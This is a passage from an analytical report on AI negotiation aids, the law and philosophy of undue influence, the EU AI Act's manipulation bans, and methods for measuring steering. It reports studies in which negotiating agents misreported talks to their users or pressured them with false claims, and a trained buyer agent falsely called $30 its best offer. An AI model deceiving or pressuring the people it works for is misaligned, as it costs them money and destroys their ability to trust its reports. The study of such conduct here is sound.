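Models also differ in their opening offers. In a numbers-only negotiation, *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that model buyers always opened at $225,000, the bottom of the range, while people opened nearer the middle. Two of the smaller models, acting as sellers, revealed their reservation values early. A Haiku agent that asks $40 for a ruby may be making a milder version of the same mistake, though Anthropic didn't test why its models set different prices.

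Developers can train an agent to open more aggressively. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer's agent that learned, through repeated practice with rewards, to start very low and concede in small steps. In one negotiation, it could pay up to $56 for an item that had cost the seller $23.24. It called $30 its best offer and got the item at that price, taking 79 percent of the surplus.

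### What a user's input adds

The employees in Project Deal had no contact with their agents after the interview. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user stays involved. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. An agent either received a written description of its user's preferences or could consult the user before and during the talks, and the user had to approve the final deal.

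Agents with an active user earned 13.7 percent more on average. The gain was 7 percent when the user gave guidance only at the start, and it disappeared when the user answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The gain therefore came from what the user told the agent, and having someone there to approve the deal added nothing by itself.

But another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the users. The researchers chose it partly because it followed its assigned preferences closely. It had an exact value for each outcome, whereas people may be unsure what an outcome is worth to them, get bored, or worry about looking greedy to a colleague. The gains persisted when two other models played the users, but this doesn't show that people would see the same gains. In the chip game, real players earned no more when they could edit the AI's moves than when they had no AI.

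Only one side had a user, so the 13.7 percent is also not what everyone would gain if users on both sides got involved. In a negotiation over price alone, one side's gain is the other's loss. The largest gains came in simple games of this kind, and there was no significant gain in two games where players divided several types of goods that they valued differently.

Users seem to have helped partly by making agents more demanding. Agents with a user opened with more extreme offers on average, made smaller concessions and held out longer. More extreme opening offers were associated with higher earnings. The apparent inconsistency with Anthropic's finding on aggressive instructions may arise because the simulated users could respond to particular offers, while Anthropic's employees could only describe a style before bargaining began.

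When agents did involve their users, they misreported the talks or left out an important alternative in about 13 percent of negotiations. One agent pressed its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller wouldn't go lower, although the seller hadn't said so. These false reports didn't lead to better deals. Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal, gave misleading reports most often, in 46 percent of its negotiations, compared with 1.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

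In further tests on four of the models, Pan and colleagues removed the final approval step but still let agents consult their users. Earnings hardly changed, and the share of negotiations in which an agent misled or unduly pressured its user fell from 13.4 to 4.3 percent, probably because agents had fewer chances to describe a deal. An approval button in Project Deal would have stopped the purchase of the second snowboard. It would have helped the bike's owner less, since the owner could have rejected $38 but would have had to rely on the same Haiku agent to say whether a better price was possible.

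## When help becomes undue influence

In Project Deal, a weaker agent sold a folding bike for $27 less than a stronger one did. It's hard to say that anyone wronged the owner, because the agent was on the owner's side and just bargained badly. Undue influence requires more than a bad price, and judges, mediators and philosophers have tried to work out what else it requires, mostly with human persuaders in mind. The European Union now has rules specifically for AI.

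### Pressure and trust in American law

American courts often start from section 177 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a nonbinding summary of contract law. It defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone whom the persuader dominates, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies them in assuming that the persuader won't act against their welfare. A contract made this way is voidable, meaning the victim can cancel it or keep it.

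RVCC's textbook chapter *Real Assent* explains that undue influence means misusing trust or power to persuade someone, so it can occur even if the persuader said nothing false. Whether persuasion was unfair is a question of fact. Courts consider factors such as how unfair the bargain was and whether the victim could get independent advice.

Some negotiation aids fit the second position better than others. A person injured by another driver has no reason to think that the driver's insurer is looking after them. A separating couple have more reason to trust a government-funded service that calls its suggested split fair. A chatbot is harder to classify because people confide in it as they would in an adviser, but its developer may have told them in the terms of service not to rely on it.

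A program also isn't a legal person, so a user would have to show that its advice counts as persuasion by the company behind it. That is easier when the company chose the figure the program recommends than when a language model learned, without anyone intending it, to recommend lower salaries to women.

The best-known American case on pressure is the California Court of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966). On 10 June 1964, police arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity, and he resigned the next day. He said he had gone about 40 hours without sleep when the superintendent and the principal came to his apartment. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, he claimed they told him the district would suspend him and publicise the proceedings unless he resigned immediately. A court dismissed the charges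 in July, but the district wouldn't take him back.

The judge, Macklin Fleming, described undue influence as excessive pressure on someone who is unusually susceptible to it. He listed seven signs of excessive pressure:

1. The persuader raises the matter at an unusual or inappropriate time.
2. The parties complete the deal in an unusual place.
3. The persuader insists on finishing at once.
4. The persuader dwells on the bad consequences of delay.
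5. Several people work on one.
6. The weaker side has no adviser.
7. The persuader says that there is no time to consult one.

The court held that the facts Odorizzi alleged could amount to undue influence and revived his case, but it didn't decide whether the district had unduly influenced him. Fleming wrote that several signs together may be enough, although defendants have tried to treat the list as a set of requirements. Alexi, a legal research service, quotes a 2013 California case, *Campbell v. Campbell*, in which the defendants argued that undue influence required all seven signs.

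Software can produce most of these signs. An agent can send an offer at midnight with a countdown, and eBay's rule for missing parcels in Ireland gives a buyer 24 hours to object before the request closes. But most of the steering described so far involved no pressure. Odorizzi knew that two officials were pushing him to sign, whereas a job candidate whose chatbot ranks remote work above equity can think about it for a week without noticing the influence. In such cases, a claim based on misplaced trust is more promising than one based on pressure.

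### Deals that call for an explanation

English courts can find undue influence in some of these cases by shifting the burden of proof. Poole, Devenney and Shaw-Mellors, in *Chapter 10 key facts checklist*, distinguish two ways of proving undue influence. A claimant can prove improper pressure directly, or show a relationship of influence and a transaction that "calls for an explanation". In the second case, the court may presume undue influence unless the other side has evidence against it.

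The leading decision is the House of Lords' 2001 ruling in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)*. It dealt with several appeals together, typically from wives who had let a bank take security over the family home for their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls didn't think such a guarantee ordinarily calls for an explanation, because a wife may have good reasons to support the business her family lives on.

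The presumption of undue influence would catch bad deals more reliably than steered ones. Suppose an English couple with £1 million to divide both rely on a service they trust. If one of them accepts £200,000 after a 20-year marriage and raising two children, a court will want to know why. If a biased suggestion instead lowers that person's share from 50 to 49 percent, they lose £10,000. A 49 percent share looks normal, so the service could do this to a thousand couples without any of the agreements looking suspicious.

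English law makes causation easier for claimants to establish. *Undue Influence* (2002), a note on the Etridge decision, mentions a later Court of Appeal ruling that a claimant doesn't have to prove she would have refused the deal without the influence. This matters for negotiation software because users can rarely show what they would have agreed to without it.

### When a third party did the persuading

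The school district both pressured Odorizzi and accepted his resignation. With a negotiation aid, the company that influences the user often isn't a party to the deal. The other side may have done nothing wrong and may already have spent money in reliance on the agreement.

Under Section 177, if an outsider exerts the undue influence, the victim can still cancel the contract unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know about the influence, and either gave something of value or relied materially on the deal.

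A seller might let a supposedly neutral aid fill in $72 as the price of a bicycle. If the buyer secretly paid for the aid, the buyer can't claim to have acted in good faith. LexPlug's *Russo v. Miller* describes a similar case: a woman with a history of psychiatric illness sold land for far too little. The people who persuaded her were secretly working for the buyers, and the court let her cancel the sale. But if the platform chose the $72 by itself because cheap goods sell faster, a buyer who knew nothing about this has paid in good faith and keeps the bicycle. The seller might have a claim against the platform under consumer law, but few people would pursue it over a few dollars.

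The rule makes sense from the buyer's side. Nobody could rely on a contract if the other party could cancel it after discovering that a chatbot had given bad advice. But under the same rule, a company can influence thousands of deals and leave each user without a claim against the person they dealt with.

The Lords in Etridge dealt with the third-party problem by requiring the innocent party, the bank, to take precautions. A bank can't see what a husband says at home, but it knows that he has a reason to pressure his wife. So it must contact her directly and get written confirmation from a solicitor that she has received advice. The solicitor should give this advice without her husband in the room. According to *Undue Influence*, these steps are meant to minimise the risk, since a bank can't eliminate it. Casemine's *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* adds that a bank that skips them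 may lose its security.

Courts have continued to extend this protection. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) covers the UK Supreme Court's June 2025 decision in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank*. A couple had borrowed money jointly, and part of it went to pay off the man's own debts. The court held that a bank must take the protective steps whenever more than a trivial part of a couple's joint loan pays off one partner's own debts.

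An insurer that invites claimants to a settlement site is in some ways like the bank, because it knows who chose the site and who pays for it. A court or regulator could require the insurer to disclose this and to suggest independent advice before anyone bids. Etridge doesn't impose this duty, since it concerns people who guarantee someone else's debts. The approach would also be hard to apply to an employer, who doesn't know which chatbot a candidate consulted. In an eBay dispute over $100, an hour with a solicitor would cost more than the item.

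Cancellation is a clumsy remedy for steering in any case. A court that cancels a contract generally returns both sides to where they started, so a claimant who settled would have to give back the money and reopen the claim. If a chatbot's advice cost a new employee $2,900 a year, cancelling her employment contract wouldn't recover that money.

### What mediators owe the parties

Human mediators can also influence a deal, and their profession has rules about how. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), which three American legal and mediation bodies adopted, make self-determination the first duty. Each party should reach a voluntary, uncoerced decision and make free and informed choices about the process and the outcome. A mediator can't guarantee that a choice is informed but should, where appropriate, tell people they can consult other professionals.

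The standards also forbid mediators to undermine self-determination for the sake of higher settlement rates, bigger fees or pressure from a court or programme. Many platforms measure settlement rates. If a company tested two suggested figures and kept whichever settled more cases, it would be undermining its users' self-determination to raise its settlement rate, which the standards forbid mediators to do.

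Proposals are more controversial. Some mediators never give an opinion on what a case is worth, while others consider it part of the job. Florida's rules allow court-appointed mediators to discuss the merits of a claim and point out possible outcomes, but not to give an opinion meant to coerce the parties or direct how they resolve an issue.

By this standard, a suggested figure is acceptable if people can easily decline it. Cybersettle's proposed messages about similar settlements would probably pass if the settlements were accurate and representative. A message promising that the insurer will raise its offer would fail, since the software couldn't know that. amica's rule that couples can't finalise a split 20 percent or more away from its suggestion is harder to judge. A mediator may withdraw from a grossly unfair agreement, but one who refused to complete any deal too far from her own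 figure would come close to directing the result.

In *Vitakis-Valchine v. Valchine* (2001), a Florida appeal court held that a judge can set aside an agreement from court-ordered mediation if the mediator obtained it through misconduct. The court accepted that pressure from a third party normally isn't enough to cancel a contract between two other people. The case involved a wife who wanted to cancel her divorce settlement. She said that the mediator had given her five minutes to decide and had threatened to tell the judge that she was to blame if the talks failed. The court sent the case back to establish what had happened.

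The wife didn't need to show that her husband was at fault, so the decision offers a way around the good-faith rule. A court could plausibly reason the same way about software that it orders people to use. The argument wouldn't extend to a private marketplace, because the Florida court was protecting its own procedures.

### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers have focused on the influence itself rather than the relationship. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue that manipulation is hidden influence. Persuasion gives people reasons openly, and coercion takes away their acceptable alternatives. Manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people decide, in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily discover. The concealment of the sponsor by the bicycle seller's aid is a clear example.

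This account does not easily cover influence that the user can see. If an app replies to every refusal by telling the user how disappointed the other side's children will be, the user may recognize the tactic and still give in. The account also leaves out the salary gap, because Susser and colleagues treat manipulation as intentional and nobody seems to have intended the gap.

Other writers think that manipulation bypasses reason. Cass Sunstein, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), calls influence manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. His definition covers the disappointed children, but it is difficult to apply to numbers because the same figure can both inform and anchor people. A seller who learns that similar bicycles sold for $95 has a good reason to ask for more, but may also give that figure more weight than it deserves.

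Moti Gorin pointed out in 2014 that manipulators can use good reasons too. A settlement site might tell claimants only about low past settlements. Even if the figures were all accurate, a claimant who reasoned carefully about them could still be misled.

A third group of accounts focuses on whose interests the influence serves. Anne Barnhill (2014) defines manipulation as influence that makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, typically in ways that aren't in their interest. Self-interest isn't enough to make influence manipulative, or every opponent in a negotiation would be a manipulator. A buyer who calls $60 a generous offer is serving their own interests, and the seller knows to discount the claim. Influence can also be manipulative without being self-interested, as when a well-meaning friend frightens someone into accepting an offer that really is good.

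Michael Klenk's account of manipulation, in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2021), probably fits software best. For Klenk, manipulators want a certain effect and don't care whether their method shows people the reasons relevant to their decision. An aid can be manipulative in this sense even if nobody meant to deceive its users. The buyer's agent that called $30 its best offer when it could pay $56 was trained with rewards for low prices, whether or not its statements were true. The fault lies with developers who choose a method for its results and never check how it achieves them.

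### Every interface needs some default

Designers can answer complaints about steering by citing *Nudge* (2008), in which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued that someone has to decide what comes first on a list and what happens if nobody chooses. Because no design is perfectly neutral, Thaler and Sunstein think it makes little sense to object to influence as such.

The need for a default doesn't justify any particular one. A court has to hear one side first, but it may not let a party pay to go first. Designers can also avoid some defaults by leaving the price box empty or shuffling the options. This takes users more time, and it doesn't work everywhere. eBay, for example, needs some rule for sellers who never reply.

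Thaler and Sunstein borrow one of their own limits, the publicity test, from the philosopher John Rawls. Under this test, nobody should adopt a policy that they would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. eBay's button marked "Continue under seller's policy" does badly on this test because the company would struggle to defend the lack of a clear warning.

*Nudge* also says that nudges should leave people better off by their own standards. That is a reasonable goal for someone choosing a pension, but in a negotiation over price, a default that leaves the buyer $5 better off leaves the seller $5 worse off. The designer needs a standard of fairness between buyer and seller, which the book wasn't meant to provide. One possible standard is that both sides approve the default before either knows whom it will favour.

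### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban on manipulation into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
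3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban doesn't depend on intent, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also stresses. A system that learned deceptive techniques in training can be banned even if its developer never intended them, which makes the ban broader than the account by Susser and colleagues. But a chatbot that gets something wrong by accident may fall outside the ban, particularly if the developer warned users and took suitable precautions.

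The condition of significant harm excludes most steering in ordinary negotiations. Harm can be financial, and the European Commission considers how severe and reversible it is, how vulnerable the victims are and how many people it affects. But the effect on each individual must also be significant. If a marketplace deceived a million sellers into accepting €3 less each, sellers would lose €3 million to buyers, but each seller's loss would be too small to meet the condition. An agent that tricked someone into giving up half of a disability settlement would be much more likely to meet it.

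A related ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It could apply to a debt-settlement agent that detects desperation and pushes harder, but this ban too requires significant harm. It doesn't list sex as a vulnerability, so a chatbot that recommends lower salaries to women would be illegal only if it broke some other law, such as a rule against discrimination.

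Both bans exclude lawful persuasion. Companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are so severe.

European consumer law has a lower threshold. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, regulators need to show only that a misleading or aggressive practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. Even accurate information can break the rules if a trader presents it misleadingly. The directive would be a better basis for a complaint about the €3 if the marketplace was dealing with consumers, but two businesses negotiating with each other can't use it.

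### AI in dispute resolution

The AI Act also has a "high-risk" category for systems that companies may sell if they meet requirements such as data quality, transparency and human oversight. Under point 8(a) of Annex III, this category includes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It also includes AI "used in a similar way" in alternative dispute resolution (ADR), such as arbitration and mediation.

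Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this provision covers far fewer negotiation aids than its wording suggests. An alternative dispute resolution (ADR) body must be the intended user, and the outcome must have legal effects for the parties. The draft excludes procedures that end in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation. For courts, it also excludes tools that the parties or their lawyers use, and the same logic would exclude a claimant's chatbot in ADR.

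Under this reading, an arbitrator's AI is high-risk but a mediator's usually isn't. The distinction protects people from decisions that others impose on them, on the assumption that people in mediation can protect themselves by refusing to agree. The experiments on suggestions and opening offers give reason to doubt that assumption. The distinction is also less clear than it looks, because the parties to a mediation can ask a court to make their agreement enforceable like a judgment. The draft mentions this possibility but leaves open whether it would make the mediator's software high-risk.

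The draft is stricter in two respects. A system can fall into the category even if the result binds only one side, as when a scheme's decision binds the trader but not the consumer. And a company can't take a system out of the category just by having a person approve its output.

These are still draft guidelines. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation ended on 23 July 2026 and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

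A change to EU consumer law fills part of the gap. *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) applies to alternative dispute resolution bodies that propose solutions or help people reach an agreement, as well as those that impose decisions. If such a body uses automated means that influence the outcome, it must tell both sides in advance, and either can ask for a person to review the result. These rules apply whether or not the software counts as AI.

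The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It also added two bans to Article 5 from 2 December 2026, but they concern sexual imagery and don't affect negotiation.

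| EU rule | What it covers | What it leaves out | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | AI that manipulates, deceives or exploits certain vulnerabilities and causes significant harm | Lawful persuasion and smaller harms | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, Annex III, point 8(a) | AI that helps an ADR body to assess facts and law, if the outcome is binding | Voluntary agreements and the parties' own tools, according to the draft guidelines | 2 December 2027 |
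| Directive 2025/2647 | Automated means that influence outcomes at consumer ADR bodies | Disputes between businesses | 20 September 2028 |

### Five warning signs

The legal tests and philosophical accounts overlap enough to suggest five conditions that make an aid's influence more likely to be undue. These conditions are an ethical guide, and no court applies them as a set.

1. The aid shifts the terms a long way. English courts look for deals that call for an explanation, and the AI Act requires significant harm.
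2. The user can't see the influence or who is behind it. This is central to the hidden-influence account, and it helped the seller in *Russo v. Miller*.
3. Whoever controls the aid gains from the shift at the user's expense. Trust of the kind that section 177 protects is then misplaced.
4. The advice depends on traits that shouldn't matter. A candidate's experience is a good reason to recommend a higher salary, but a candidate's sex is not. Desperation may predict what someone will accept, but it says nothing about what their claim is worth.
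5. The user has no practical way to refuse. Most of the signs in Odorizzi's case concern this, and so does a mediator's duty to protect self-determination.

A large shift isn't wrong in itself, but it requires a better explanation from the operator. A conflict of interest is also normal between opponents, who expect it. It becomes serious when the user doesn't know about it, because people have no reason to discount advice they think is neutral.

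The chance to refuse is a weak safeguard in that situation. The seller with the hidden sponsor could have changed the $72 at any time but saw no need to. But an aid that relies on irrelevant traits can be unfair even without a conflict of interest. When a chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries, they lose out even though its developer gains nothing.

### A tuned valuation and a midpoint rule

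The whiplash and blind-bidding examples are almost the same if judged only by the size of the reduction. In the first, the insurer tuned its software to recommend 20 percent less for pain and suffering, which lowered the middle of the recommended range by 15 percent, from $10,800 to $9,180. In the second, a claimant who bid their true limit of $50,000 against an insurer's shaded bid got $55,833 under the midpoint rule, 14 percent less than the $65,000 that two honest bids would have produced.

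The midpoint rule and tuned software differ most in what the claimant can find out. The midpoint rule is simple arithmetic that the site can publish, and a lawyer can explain why bidding an honest limit is a mistake. A claimant facing tuned software sees only an offer and can't tell whether it reflects the injury or a savings target. The insurer also controls the tuning and keeps the savings, whereas under the midpoint rule a one-dollar change in either side's bid moves the settlement by the same amount.

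Neither method has to depend on irrelevant traits, and both claimants can refuse. The bidder can decline the invitation but is bound once the bids cross. The other claimant can reject the offer and sue, though an extra $1,620 may not be worth the trouble.

The midpoint rule therefore shows little sign of undue influence, although it rewards experience and insurers have more of it. The tuned valuation is more worrying, but its influence isn't necessarily undue. Claimants know that the other driver's insurer wants to pay less, and an insurer may set itself a low budget without telling them. The influence becomes undue if the adjuster presents the figure as a neutral program's estimate of the injury's worth. The claimant then has a reason to trust the figure, and the insurer is hiding both the tuning and its own interest in it.

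Even then, the law would probably not help much. In an American court, the claimant would have to show a relationship of trust with an opponent's insurer, and might do better to argue misrepresentation. In Europe, the insurance heading in the AI Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not the valuation of car-accident claims. The dispute-resolution heading doesn't apply either, because the insurer is a party to the dispute. Article 5 would apply only if the software counted as AI, its technique was deceptive and the loss was significant, which a loss of $1,620 may not be.

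Small changes could also make the midpoint rule objectionable. If insurers paid the site to use the midpoint for claimants with lawyers and to settle at the claimant's own demand for everyone else, the claimant who bid $50,000 would get only $50,000 without a lawyer. If the site didn't disclose this, it would be using the formula to benefit insurers at the expense of the people least likely to notice.

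## How undue influence could be measured

Steering is a causal effect, so measuring it means comparing what people agreed to with what they would have agreed to otherwise. The whiplash claimant who was offered $1,620 less because of tuned software can't discover the loss, since nobody can see what the same claim would have settled for under other software. But researchers can estimate the effect across many similar disputes if they randomly assign which version of the aid each one gets.

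### Choosing the comparison

To measure how far a different suggestion would move the terms, researchers need to compare two versions of the aid that differ only in the figure they suggest. Comparing disputes with and without the aid shows what introducing it changed but can miss this effect, as with the human conciliators in the €10 experiment.

In both designs, the fair comparison includes everyone randomly given the aid, even those who ignored it. People who consult an aid may be more anxious or less experienced than people who don't, so comparing users with non-users would confuse the aid's effect with those differences. Zhu and colleagues used the fair comparison in the chip game and estimated that access to the Delegate raised a player's gain by an average of 2.8 percentage points of the group's possible total (p = 0.067).

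### The anchoring index

In 1995, Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, described a way to measure how strongly a number pulls people's estimates. A calibration group first makes estimates without seeing any anchor. The 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates then serve as the low and high anchors for other people. The index divides the gap between the two groups' answers by the gap between the anchors:

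Anchoring index = (median with high anchor − median with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchor made no difference, and 1 means that the answers moved as far as the anchor did. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) gives about 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual index for people making estimates alone. In a negotiation the other side also influences the outcome, and the computer suggestions for dividing $2 had an index of a little under 0.2.

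Here is an invented example. A settlement site handles hundreds of similar injury claims. Last year they settled for $50,000 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of $10,000. If the amounts follow a bell curve, the 15th and 85th percentiles are close to $40,000 and $60,000. The site shows each new claimant one of these two figures, chosen at random. Claims with the low suggestion settle for $46,000 on average, and claims with the high one for $54,000. The index is 8,000 / 20,000, or 0.4. (The example uses averages because they make the sample size easy to calculate. With real claims, medians would keep one enormous settlement from distorting the result.)

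A third group with no suggestion adds something the index can't show. Suppose that group settles for $52,000 on average. Each figure then gets its own index:

One-sided index = (outcome with the figure − outcome without it) / (figure − outcome without it)

The index is −6,000 / −12,000, or 0.5, for the low suggestion and 2,000 / 8,000, or 0.25, for the high one, so the low suggestion has twice the effect by this measure. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* used this version of the index but had no usable control group, so it substituted an official estimate. If the settlement site did the same with last year's $50,000, both indexes would be 0.4 and the difference would disappear.

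### How many disputes a test needs

Settlements vary for many reasons, so a small test can miss a real effect. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it exists, and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of disputes needed in each group is then:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / gap)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With a standard deviation of $10,000, detecting the $8,000 gap takes about 25 settled disputes per group. Detecting a $2,000 gap takes about 390 per group, because a gap a quarter as large needs 16 times as many disputes.

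Detecting an effect takes fewer disputes than measuring it precisely. With 25 disputes per group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the index in the example would run from about 0.1 to 0.7. With 390 per group, it would run from about 0.33 to 0.47.

The example also has an ethical problem, because some claimants get a suggestion of $40,000 when others with the same injury get $60,000. A site could limit the harm by varying the figure only within a range that a competent adviser could defend, such as $48,000 to $52,000. At an index of 0.4, that $4,000 difference would move settlements by $1,600, and the test would need about 610 disputes per group. A large platform could collect that many quickly, but a small court might need years.

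### Who gains, and which deals fail

An $8,000 gap means little without knowing how much there was to divide. Suppose that going to court would leave the claimant with $30,000 after legal costs and cost the insurer $70,000. These are their reservation values, and the claimant's share of the surplus is:

Claimant's share = (settlement − claimant's limit) / (insurer's limit − claimant's limit)

The claimant gets 40 percent of the surplus at $46,000 and 60 percent at $54,000, so the higher suggestion moves a fifth of the surplus to the claimant.

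The suggestion may also change how many disputes settle. Petrowsky and colleagues point out that an agreement has a value only if people reach one, so the average settlement leaves out the failures. Suppose that 90 percent of claims settle with the low suggestion and 75 percent with the high one. If each failure counts as $30,000 for the claimant, claimants average $44,400 with the low suggestion and $48,000 with the high one, a gain of $3,600 instead of the $8,000 seen among settled claims alone. The insurer's average cost rises by $9,600, from $48,400 to $58,000. The $6,000 difference between the insurer's added cost and the claimants' gain is surplus lost to the extra failures.

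A report on an aid should give the agreement rate next to the average settlement. The disputes that settle under one suggestion may differ from those that settle under another. Comparing all disputes, including those that don't settle, avoids this problem.

### Weight of advice

The anchoring index compares groups. A second measure, the weight of advice, follows one person:

Weight of advice = (final figure − initial figure) / (advice − initial figure)

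The weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards a suggestion, as a share of the original distance. If a claimant plans to demand $70,000, reads a suggestion of $50,000 and then demands $62,000, the weight is 0.4, because the claimant has moved $8,000 of the $20,000 distance. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. On average, people moved 32 percent of the way towards advice from advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37 percent for neutral descriptions and 48 percent for those suggesting high quality. An aid's description can therefore steer people too, and a company that calls its program an expert will probably move them further with the same figure.

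An average weight can hide very different reactions, a point that *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* attributes to earlier work by Soll and Larrick. If four of ten claimants fully adopt the suggestion and six ignore it, the average is 0.4, the same as if all ten had moved 40 percent of the way. The first pattern is more worrying if the four are the people without lawyers.

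Researchers also adjust the data in ways that suit estimates better than bargaining. The weight is undefined when someone's first figure equals the advice, and *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* follows the common practice of changing values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which affected only 2.67 percent of its observations. But a claimant who takes offence at the $50,000 suggestion and demands $80,000 has a weight of −0.5, and recording that as 0 would hide a reaction that can end negotiations.

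The weight of advice works best for demands and offers, which one person controls. It requires people to state a figure before they see the aid's, which may make them stick to their own. Since people can change their minds without advice, a test still needs a group that reconsiders its figure without seeing a suggestion.

### Satisfaction, regret and compliance

People care about more than price in a negotiation. In *What do people value when they negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) asked students, members of the public and practitioners what mattered to them. The answers fell into 20 categories, which theorists sorted into four groups: feelings about the outcome, oneself, the process and the relationship. The resulting questionnaire, the Subjective Value Inventory, measures these feelings with 16 questions, including one on whether the negotiation built a good foundation for a future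 relationship.

The inventory can detect harm that the price doesn't show, such as when an aid gets a tenant a lower rent but leaves the landlord furious. It is much worse at detecting a loss the user doesn't know about. *What Makes Negotiators Happy?* notes that negotiators often get little objective feedback and lack benchmarks for judging their results. The fairness ratings in Project Deal had the same weakness.

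Higher satisfaction can even accompany a worse deal. *Disconnecting Negotiated Outcomes and Evaluations* (Galinsky, Medvec and Mussweiler, 2002) found that negotiators who focused on their targets got better deals but were less satisfied with them. Reminding them of their lower limit afterwards raised their satisfaction. A settlement site could likewise improve its ratings, without increasing any settlement, by congratulating each claimant on beating their minimum.

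Behaviour after the deal is harder to influence in this way. A platform could record how many people carry out the agreement, try to reopen it or say six months later that they regret it. But people also fail to comply for other reasons. A defendant may miss a payment after losing a job, for example. And someone who accepted 49 percent of the marital property instead of 50 because of a biased suggestion has no reason to regret it until they learn about the bias.

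### Disclosing the interest behind the aid

All of these measures describe steering, which may be harmless. Testing for undue influence requires changing one suspicious feature at a time. Concealment is the most natural one to start with. Researchers can tell half of the users who pays for the aid and where its figure comes from, then check whether it steers them less than the other half.

A test of how a figure's stated source influences people should keep the figure constant. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, people guessed how many others were in a photograph and then received advice, supposedly either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 people. Only the label differed, so it accounted for any difference in how people responded. A settlement site could attribute the same $50,000 figure to "a valuation program" for some claimants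 and to "a valuation program paid for by the insurer" for others.

Measuring how much disclosure reduces the pull takes far more disputes than measuring the pull itself. Suppose disclosure halves the $8,000 gap to $4,000. The test needs four groups, because the high and low suggestions must each be tried with and without disclosure. Detecting the $4,000 reduction with 80 percent power takes about 196 settled disputes per group, or 784 in total, compared with 50 for the original test.

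The best recent evidence on disclosure comes from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book that they expected to receive. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 percent of people picked one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2 percent did. When the researchers warned people and labelled the sponsored books with the same chatbot, 55.5 percent still picked one, which wasn't a statistically significant difference.

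Labels could still have some effect despite that result. The standard errors are compatible with a true reduction of about 12 percentage points, though even that would leave most of the chatbot's influence in place. The researchers also ran the labelled version in February 2026, about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so people weren't randomly assigned to one or the other.

Warnings also failed in a different setting. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards the tool's position, most didn't notice, and warning them before or after they wrote made no difference. Disclosure may also change what people think of an aid without changing what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) finds this pattern in earlier studies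 of AI-generated content, where labels affected people's evaluations more readily than what they selected or shared. A test of disclosure for a negotiation aid should therefore measure the terms people agree to, since they might rate the aid as less trustworthy and still accept the same prices.

Disclosure can reduce an AI's influence when it gives people a reason to argue. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Some first read a message saying that the chatbot's training data leaned towards the party they opposed and hinting at the political ties of its developer's founder. This message reduced the change in their beliefs by 28 percent, and they argued back more. A vaguer message about bias in general had less effect.

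But the researchers had told the chatbot to stay truthful, and it was defending the consensus among economists. The warning made people resist advice that was probably right. So if a settlement aid loses influence once claimants learn that the insurer paid for it, they may have trusted it too much before, or they may now be rejecting an accurate estimate. Researchers would also have to check the aid's estimate against something independent, such as court awards for similar injuries.

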